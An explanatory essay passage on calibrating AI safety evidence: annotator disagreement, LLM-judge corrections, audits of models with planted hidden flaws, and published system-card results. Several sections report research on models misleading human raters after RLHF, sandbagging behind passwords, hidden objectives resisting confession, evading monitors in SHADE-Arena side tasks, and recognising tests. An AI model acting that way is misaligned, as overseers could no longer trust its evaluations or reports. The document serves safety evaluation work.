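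In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of low agreement: a rater misunderstands the task, the written policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. The researchers studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled, and fitted simple rules to each person's labels to see what that person was reacting to.

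Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely and the instructions were to judge only the reply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes another error. In about 30% of cases, three annotators failed to agree on whether a conversation involved non-violent crime. Some had chosen only a related category, such as financial harm, when they could have chosen both. Clearer instructions or better training should fix mistakes like these.

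Other raters objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging what the user had said. Oesterling and colleagues count this as ambiguity because the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough. Yet they treat a very similar case as a difference in values. In that case, a chatbot responded to a user who believed the Earth was flat by talking kindly about nature and asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and differences in values is blurry, because making a policy clearer often means deciding whose values it should follow.

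Rewriting the policy and asking the raters again can show whether they disagreed because of its wording or because of their values. If they now agree and are content with the rule, the wording was the problem. If they apply the rule but think it is wrong, they differ in values, and training will not produce real agreement.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found that two of them applied different standards for "boundaries". One gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2. The other thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. Averaging the two gives a 3, a score neither psychiatrist agrees with. It would be more useful to publish both standards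 and the share of answers that meets each, and let the developer defend its choice of standard.

The same study shows why evaluators should be careful when they describe one expert as more worried than another. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later describes higher scores on the harm scales as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries gave average scores above 4.7 on both harm scales, and so was either the most alarmed of the three or the least, depending on which description is right.

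### Ability and readiness to flag

Two raters can be equally good at recognising harm and still disagree because one of them needs more convincing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two qualities. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is, and that the rater flags everything above some threshold. The rater's ability is the distance between the average impression of harmful outputs and that of harmless ones, written d′ ("d prime"). The rater's threshold is written c:

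d′ = z(share of harmful outputs flagged) − z(share of harmless outputs flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful outputs flagged) + z(share of harmless outputs flagged)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A positive c means that the rater is reluctant to flag. The figures below are invented:

| Rater | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
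|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 22 | 0.51 |
| Less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

The reluctant rater misses half of the harmful outputs but is as good as the balanced rater at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. A manager might mistake the misses for incompetence, yet a flag from the reluctant rater is much stronger evidence of harm than a flag from the balanced one. If the reluctant rater were asked to flag more readily, the two raters' results would match. The same instruction would not help the less able rater, who would catch more harmful outputs only by also flagging more harmless ones.

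Calculating d′ requires outputs whose true status is known. Without them, researchers can still see whether raters differ by a constant amount. *StereoTales* (2026) compared people's and language models' judgements of how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. Model families differed mostly in how harsh or lenient they were overall, which evaluators can correct by subtracting each rater's average. That correction would not have fixed the ratings of the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries.

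### Answers that persuade

A reviewer's error rate also depends on who or what produced the material. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to give answers that get high ratings. If these raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model may learn to give more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now old. One set answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The question-answering models were trained in two ways, once on ratings of similar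 arguments and once on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. The reading models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tend to try. The evaluators spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they were not being lazy.

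Signal detection helps to show whether the evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just readier to approve everything. The model trained on general preferences was right about half the time, so evaluators who could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would make mistakes about half the time, however readily they approved answers. The evaluators' error rate on this model rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, so they had lost most of their already small ability to tell the difference.

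Whether ordinary training has this effect is much less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program that scored the answers during training never saw the passages, so it could only reward answers for sounding right, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

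The critics repeated the training on general preferences with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. With the new model but the old shortened passages, accuracy barely improved, but that pattern was still absent. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. The critics did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

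People approved far more wrong answers from one version of the model than from another, whatever caused the models to argue as they did. Evaluators' error rate on one model's outputs may therefore be much too low an estimate for the next model's.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), had people make choices in a simulated marketplace with the help of an AI assistant, and estimated how much each of four misleading tactics worsened their decisions. Before the assistant was trained on human feedback, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected true statements) were about equally harmful. After training, paltering became more harmful, while vague, evasive wording became less so. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence in a transcript is true would miss paltering.

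## Methods for calibrating each source

An evaluator who knows how a source errs can correct for its errors. The methods all start with cases whose answers are known. They differ in how many such cases they need and in what must stay the same between those cases and new ones.

### Scoring stated probabilities

To find out whether stated probabilities are any good, an evaluator needs a score that people or models cannot improve by misstating what they believe. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

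Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance that a model will leak its users' data. If the expert says 20%, the expected score is 0.16. Saying 5% raises it to 0.1825, and saying 0% raises it to 0.20. If the expert believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

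Scoring experts on the gap itself, rather than its square, would reward dishonesty. An expert who believes the risk is 20% would have an expected gap of 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting 0%, so an expert who wanted a good score would report no risk.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities given to a disaster that then happens. If one expert gave the disaster a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores would be 0.980 and 0.9998. Their log losses, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 4.6 and 9.2. Wu and colleagues point out that the Brier penalty is bounded, while the log penalty for a confident error grows without limit. They also prove that their Behavioral Alignment Score rewards truthful confidence, and describe a weighted version for settings where errors are especially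 serious.

### Recalibration on held-out cases

Correcting poor calibration requires a set of cases the model was not trained on, each with a stated probability and a known outcome.

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the stated odds by a constant T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed among cases with similar stated probabilities, and merges neighbouring groups where necessary to keep the original order.

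Model B from the earlier invented example, which gave 95% confidence to half of its answers and 70% to the other half, shows the difference:

| | Answers stated at 95% | Answers stated at 70% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 95% | 70% | 0.231 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 81% | 60% | 0.200 |
| Isotonic regression | 90% | 30% | 0.150 |
| Share actually right | 90% | 30% | |

Temperature scaling has only one constant to adjust and cannot move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, so it leaves the weaker answers' probabilities far too high. Isotonic regression fits perfectly here, partly because the table's scores come from the same answers used to fit it. With few cases, it also fits the noise and does worse on new cases. Neither method would help model A, which gave every answer the same confidence, so its Brier score would stay at 0.24.

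Recalibration fails when the tasks change. A 95% rating from model B multiplies the odds that an answer is right by six. If the model gets 60% of answers right overall, an answer it rates at 95% has a 90% chance of being right. If it moves to harder tasks and gets only 30% right overall, the same factor of six gives a 72% chance. An evaluator who knows the new success rate can correct for that, but the factor may also shrink on harder tasks. A new model needs a new set of held-out cases, since the answers it rates at 95% may be right at a quite different rate.

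### Correcting the rate that a judge reports

An evaluator can correct the share of outputs that an automated judge flags if the judge's error rates are known. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way of doing this for disease screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for its true positive rate, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it clears:

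corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this for language models by rearranging the relation used earlier to calculate the expected attack success rate.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of all outputs, including 85% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The corrected rate of harmful outputs is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 3.75%. About 60% of the flags are false alarms.

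Now suppose the same judge flags only 4%. The corrected rate is −0.01 / 0.80, or −1.25%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs should flag about 5% even if every output is harmless. With 500 outputs, the judge would flag 20 instead of the expected 25, and chance alone would produce 20 or fewer almost a fifth of the time. The evaluator can report zero as the best estimate, with an upper limit of about 1.4% if the judge's error rates are exactly right. With 10,000 outputs, 400 flags instead of 500 would be far too few to attribute to chance. The judge must be wrongly flagging a smaller share of harmless outputs than the evaluator thought, so the evaluator has to measure its specificity again on outputs like these.

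When harm is rare, the specificity estimate usually causes the most trouble. If people labelled 100 outputs as harmless and the judge cleared 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 89% to 98%. If that judge then flags 8% of outputs, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from zero to almost 8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of automated recommendations, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

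*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a more careful example from peer review. A classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 pairs of similar comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers set negative estimates to zero. They also varied both error rates when calculating confidence intervals, so the intervals include the uncertainty from having few human-labelled pairs.

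No correction can fix the results of a judge that flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge passed a whole batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### When the judge is worth using

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and an approximate rule for dividing human labels between harmless and harmful outputs. In the 8% example, the rule works out to nearly seven harmless outputs for every harmful one. With 1,000 labels divided this way and 10,000 judged outputs, the estimate would be 3.75%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points.

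But if people labelled 1,000 outputs chosen at random, the margin would be about 1.2 points without the judge. Lee and colleagues also found that, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

Human labels are more useful in cases where the judge is least reliable. Evaluators can find these cases with the two-judge comparison that Erez and colleagues used, unless both judges make the same mistakes.

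### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge labels all of them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

In the original version λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

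Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 outputs. People label 500 of them and find 21 harmful (4.2%), while the judge flags 45 of the same 500 (9%). The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious outputs than the full set, so the human figure is probably a little high. Setting λ to 1 lowers the estimate to 3.2%. With the error rates from the earlier example, however, that estimate would be noisier than the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms would add more error than its labels remove. The best λ for those error rates is about 0.39, which gives 3.8% and makes the 500 human labels about as informative as 700.

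The method gives biased estimates if the labelled sample comes from a different source than the outputs being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older model that gave harmful outputs 20% of the time. The judge would have flagged 21% of that model's outputs, so with λ at 1 the correction subtracts one percentage point. If the judge flags 8% of the new model's outputs, the corrected estimate is 7%, but the true rate is 3.75%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common harm is.

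They may depend on which model wrote the outputs, however. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
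| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the judge's scores with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse, and the narrow interval did not reflect the error. The judge was poor at marking Gemma 3. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on Gemma 3. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, so when it is close to 0, a small error in the error rates produces a large error in the result. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

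On mathematics questions the judge was more accurate on both models, and its measured error rates did not differ clearly between them. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction still put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer who claims that a new model is slightly safer than the last one could easily make the same mistake by applying one correction to both.

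Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judged result state whether and how they corrected it, give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. If the judge is weak, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than try other corrections until one gives a pleasing number.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

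In an audit, people or programs search a model for hidden problems. Researchers can measure an audit's detection rate by running it on model organisms, and its false-alarm rate by running it on clean models.

Early auditing games used very few models. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective of a single model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and extra training makes the models less likely to confess. An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

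The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that altered the target's activations to make it more honest lowered success to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

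The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between flaws. Using conversation alone, the investigator recognised a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but recognised that a model deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An evaluator who wants to rule out a particular flaw needs the detection rate for that flaw.

AuditBench also has no clean models among its targets, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would make ten false accusations against a clean model. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator wrongly names a given flaw in 5% of clean models. If it fails to name that flaw in a new model, a 20% prior probability that the model has the flaw would fall to 14.5% using the detection rate for ordinary conversation, and to 10% using the rate for the best tool.

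### A game with innocent decoys

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include clean models. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, but two of them had odd habits to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people spent 160 hours looking for the sandbaggers, and then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They gave these probabilities:

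| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first 160 hours | Probability after 80 more hours with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |
| Brier score | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

A team that wrote 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. The blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model, and Cedar's wrong answers looked entirely natural.

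The scores probably exaggerate how wrong the blue team was. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every innocent model, which rewarded crossing those thresholds rather than reporting honest probabilities. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. Future games meant to produce usable probabilities should reward a low Brier score instead.

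Training on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking test that Oak was failing on purpose. The game had only one blue team and too few models to provide error rates, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim any.

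*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical flag for sandbagging, which looks for patterns of results that are surprising given a model's overall level. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. At that threshold, it flagged 28 of 31 runs in which models underperformed on selected questions, but only 11 of 31 in which they underperformed everywhere. Not being flagged therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 for selective sandbagging and 0.72 for uniform sandbagging. It would lower a 20% prior probability of sandbagging to under 3% in the selective case, but only to 15% in the uniform one.

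### Errors in the controls

A detection rate is reliable only if the tested models actually have the flaws planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. If the other six had no flaw to find, an audit of all 13 that caught every real flaw would have had a measured detection rate of 54%.

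The threshold for raising an alarm can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a published lie detector that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the detector caught 73.2% of lies. Given a 20% prior probability of a lie, the absence of an alarm would lower that probability to about 1% using the published figure, but only to about 6% using the corrected one.

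Small flaws are harder to find than large ones, even for a good auditor. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for errors planted in 24 medical risk models and found 23. Some of the errors were reversals, in which a factor that should raise the predicted risk lowers it, or vice versa. The language model missed the smallest reversal in all three of its attempts, so its overall detection rate of 96% is a poor guide to how well it finds flaws of that size.

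### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with brief training on a narrow subject, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training left recognisable traces inside 33 model organisms. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might not leave such obvious traces. The password-locked models in the sandbagging game may also have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms to pursue its own aim.

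Tests on models with planted flaws can also underestimate how well a tool works. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. In one published collection, conversation quality fell to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural the written reasoning looked fell to 47%. Retraining the models with a gentler method recovered much of the loss. In another collection of 19 models, a common tool for reading a model's internal state revealed more about the flaw in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models could therefore make that tool look worse than it would on a healthy one.

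Sandbaggers like Cedar may also be unusually hard to catch because the red team directly trained them to underperform. If a model decided to sandbag, its written reasoning might show this, but Cedar had no such reasoning to read.

Nobody has a collection of natural hidden flaws large enough to settle this, but an evaluator can at least avoid relying on one way of training flaws into test models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession. An evaluator deciding how reassuring it is that an audit found nothing should use the lower figure.

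### Weighting experts by their record

Evaluators who consult several experts usually average their answers or take the median. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each seed question, experts give three figures, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

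In the invented example below, two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the low figure | 1 | 1 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 3 |
| Between middle and high | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 87% | 13% |

Expert B gave narrower ranges, but four of the ten answers fell outside them. If A now puts the risk of some harm at 1% and B puts it at 10%, the weighted estimate is 2.2%, compared with 5.5% for a simple average.

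With only ten questions, a single answer can change the weights. If one of the three answers above B's high figure had fallen inside the range, B's calibration score would have been 0.31, B's weight 43%, and the combined estimate 4.9%.

The evidence on whether performance weights help is mixed. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set weights using 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. On a score that combined calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They were less well calibrated than equal weights, but won because their ranges were much narrower. In an earlier comment on the method, Robert Clemen (2008) tested it in 14 studies, using questions left out of the weighting, and found no clear advantage. Equal weights may be the better choice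 for a safety evaluator, because a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

Cooke's model could be applied to AI risk with seed questions about benchmark scores or the results of trials that are about to finish. It would have suited the biosecurity experts in the earlier survey, because a question about the threshold that AI had already crossed could have separated those who were following the technology from those who were not. But an expert who forecasts benchmarks well may know little about epidemics, so the relevance of the weights depends on how closely the seed questions match the risk being assessed.

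### When there is almost no ground truth

All of these methods need known cases, and there are hardly any of catastrophic behaviour. Suppose an evaluator wanted to use the judge that clears 95% of harmless outputs to measure a harm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points. People would have to label more than a million harmless outputs just to estimate the judge's specificity precisely enough.

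Evaluators can learn more by using the judge to choose which outputs people read. Suppose a stricter judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. People read all 1,000 and find 20 harmful ones. They also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the 99,000 unflagged outputs, or about 99, could still be harmful, so the total is between 20 and roughly 120. This takes 4,000 labels. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged outputs, so further reading should focus on them.

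Evaluators can also choose how rare a planted flaw is. For example, they could train a model to misbehave on one prompt in 10,000 and see whether the audit finds the misbehaviour. This would measure how well the audit detects rare behaviour, even if nobody knows how often that behaviour occurs naturally. The doubts about planted flaws still apply, and a failure to detect the flaw would be more informative than a success.

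Experts asked for the probability of a catastrophe can instead estimate the probability of each step leading to it. A controlled trial can check a forecast of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, though nobody can check a forecast that it will help cause an epidemic. The evaluator can correct the estimates for tested steps and give wide ranges for the rest. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

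Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct answers to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This training does no harm to a model that wasn't sandbagging, and it gives evaluators a better measure of what the model can do.

The conditions under which each correction holds are as follows:

| Source | Known answers required | Correction available | When it stops holding |
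|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities stated by a model or an expert | Held-out cases with outcomes | Temperature scaling or isotonic regression | The tasks, the question's wording or the model changes |
| Automated judge with error rates measured elsewhere | Human labels for harmful and harmless outputs | Rogan-Gladen | The judge's error rates differ on the new outputs, or it barely separates harmful from harmless |
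| Automated judge with a fresh human sample | Human labels for a random sample of the same outputs | Prediction-powered inference | The sample comes from another model or another mix of prompts |
| Red team, audit or interrogation | Models with confirmed planted flaws, and clean decoys | Likelihood ratio from detection and false-alarm rates | The real flaw is subtler or better hidden than the planted ones, or the model recognises the test |
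| Panel of experts | Seed questions from the same field | Cooke's weights | The seed questions are too few, or call for different knowledge |

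## How published safety reports combine these sources

Evaluators who know how often each source errs still have to work out how much confidence several agreeing results justify. A published safety report may contain dozens of reassuring results, but each one adds to the others only if the tests miss problems in different models.

### When two tests fail together

Suppose two tests, with invented error rates, each clear 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Passing one test multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9 (0.90 / 0.10). If the tests err independently, 81% of safe models (0.90 × 0.90) and 1% of unsafe ones (0.10 × 0.10) pass both, so passing both multiplies those odds by 81.

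Now suppose that 8% of unsafe models recognise testing and behave well on both tests for that reason. Each test on its own still clears 10% of unsafe models, so the other 92% account for only 2 percentage points of that. Their chance of passing a given test is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. The share of all unsafe models that pass both tests is:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² = 0.0804

Safe models still pass both tests 81% of the time, so the evidence favours safety by 0.81 / 0.0804, or about 10 to 1, and the second test has added almost no evidence.

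| Tests passed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Odds in favour of safety | A 20% prior of being unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Two, independent errors | 1% | 81% | 81 to 1 | 0.3% |
| Two, 8% of unsafe models recognise testing | 8.0% | 81% | 10 to 1 | 2.4% |
| Three, 8% recognise testing | 8.0% | 73% | 9 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Two of these and one that recognition does not affect | 0.8% | 73% | 91 to 1 | 0.3% |

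A third test of the same kind makes the evidence slightly weaker, because more than 99% of the unsafe models that pass two tests recognise testing. Those models are certain to pass again, whereas a safe model has a one in ten chance of failing. The third test in the last row has the same error rates but works equally well on models that recognise testing, so it restores nearly all the lost evidence.

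To reveal the problem, evaluators would have to run both tests on the same positive controls and count how many pass both. Measuring each test's error rates separately would not be enough, because those rates are the same in both scenarios. This takes many controls. With 20 unsafe models as controls, there is a 19% chance that none would pass both tests, even if 8% of such models recognise testing.

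### From many results to one conclusion

Anthropic combines its evidence by judgement rather than by multiplying likelihood ratios. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the process. The company collects evidence from automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside assessments and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the findings mean for the overall risk.

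The arguments are separate for each threat model, a description of one way a catastrophe might happen. For Opus 4.8, the threats included a model covertly acting against human interests, greatly accelerating research in a dangerous field, or helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Separate arguments are sensible because a good result on weapons should not offset a bad one on deception.

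However, at least two of the arguments share a premise. On both covert action and research, Anthropic reasons that Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview, whose risks it had already assessed. If that assessment was too optimistic, both arguments are weaker too. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think they posed significant safety risks. It also described the model as both its best-aligned so far and better than earlier ones at getting around restrictions.

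Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work on computer security, but released Opus 4.8 to everyone. A less capable model does not necessarily pose less risk when many more people can use it, so the Opus 4.8 card also considers whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments.

The conclusion also depends on where a company sets its thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shortly before the Opus 4.8 assessment. The old version applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The new one applies to a model that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The level of harm also changed, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. On a plain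 reading, the new threshold requires more help from the model but less harm from the weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its past arguments hold under either wording. Readers comparing conclusions across reports still need to check whether the threshold has changed.

Sources also sometimes disagree. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained of overconfidence and mild sycophancy. Yet the model did more than ten times as well as Opus 4.7 on an overconfidence test that asked for the exact command to run an unfamiliar program. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the feedback does not match its measured trends, but does not think it significantly contradicts the overall picture. The sources could both be right, since a model can learn to admit that it does not know a command and still argue too confidently about history. In that case, the test is useful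 evidence about commands, but the complaints are better evidence of how the model behaves in conversation.

### Unwilling or unable

Evidence that a model behaves well is weaker if the model could misbehave without anyone noticing. Anthropic tests models' ability to act covertly, and says explicitly that if a model did too well, the company could no longer trust its behavioural evidence or its monitoring.

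One of these tests, SHADE-Arena (not the attack program Shade), gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without arousing suspicion. A second model monitors the whole attempt. Opus 4.8 completed the side task undetected in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read Opus's reasoning, and in 12% when it could not.

The 1% is difficult to interpret on its own. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 tried the side task in only about a third of attempts, compared with about 90% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Some of its low score reflects unwillingness, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task. A model that refuses in a test might be willing in another situation.

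To separate willingness from skill, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 on examples of successful covert behaviour from a different set of tasks. With reasoning, the model then completed the side task 52% of the time, up from 20%, and did so undetected 2.5% of the time, up from 1.3%. Dividing these figures shows that the monitor missed about 6.5% of completed side tasks before the training and 4.8% afterwards. The model had become much more willing but no better at hiding, which is good evidence that it lacked the skill.

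That result holds for monitors that can read a model's reasoning, and it may not extend to other models. Opus 4.8 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in about 93% of attempts at the highest effort, while Mythos Preview did so in only about 21%.

Tests of willingness and tests of ability can also both mislead if the model recognises them, since it could behave well on the first and deliberately fail the second. The training experiment is less vulnerable to this, because training a model to succeed can recover abilities it was hiding, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

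### How far to discount for evaluation awareness

Opus 4.8 was less likely than Haiku 4.5 to write that it might be in a test, but more likely than some other recent models. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looked for awareness in two other ways.

In one experiment, Opus 4.8 very consistently judged transcripts of real work inside Anthropic to be more realistic than transcripts of tests, except for a narrow group of tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The model can therefore tell most of Anthropic's tests from real use when asked. This doesn't prove that it considers the question unprompted, or that it behaves differently when it does.

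In the second method, which addresses behaviour, Anthropic's researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's activations, suppressed them, and observed whether the model behaved worse. The effects were only moderate. If the model's good conduct had depended entirely on recognising tests, suppressing that recognition should have changed its behaviour a lot, so this is some evidence that the behavioural results are genuine. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the recognition the researchers removed. Altering activations can also distort a model's behaviour in other ways, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

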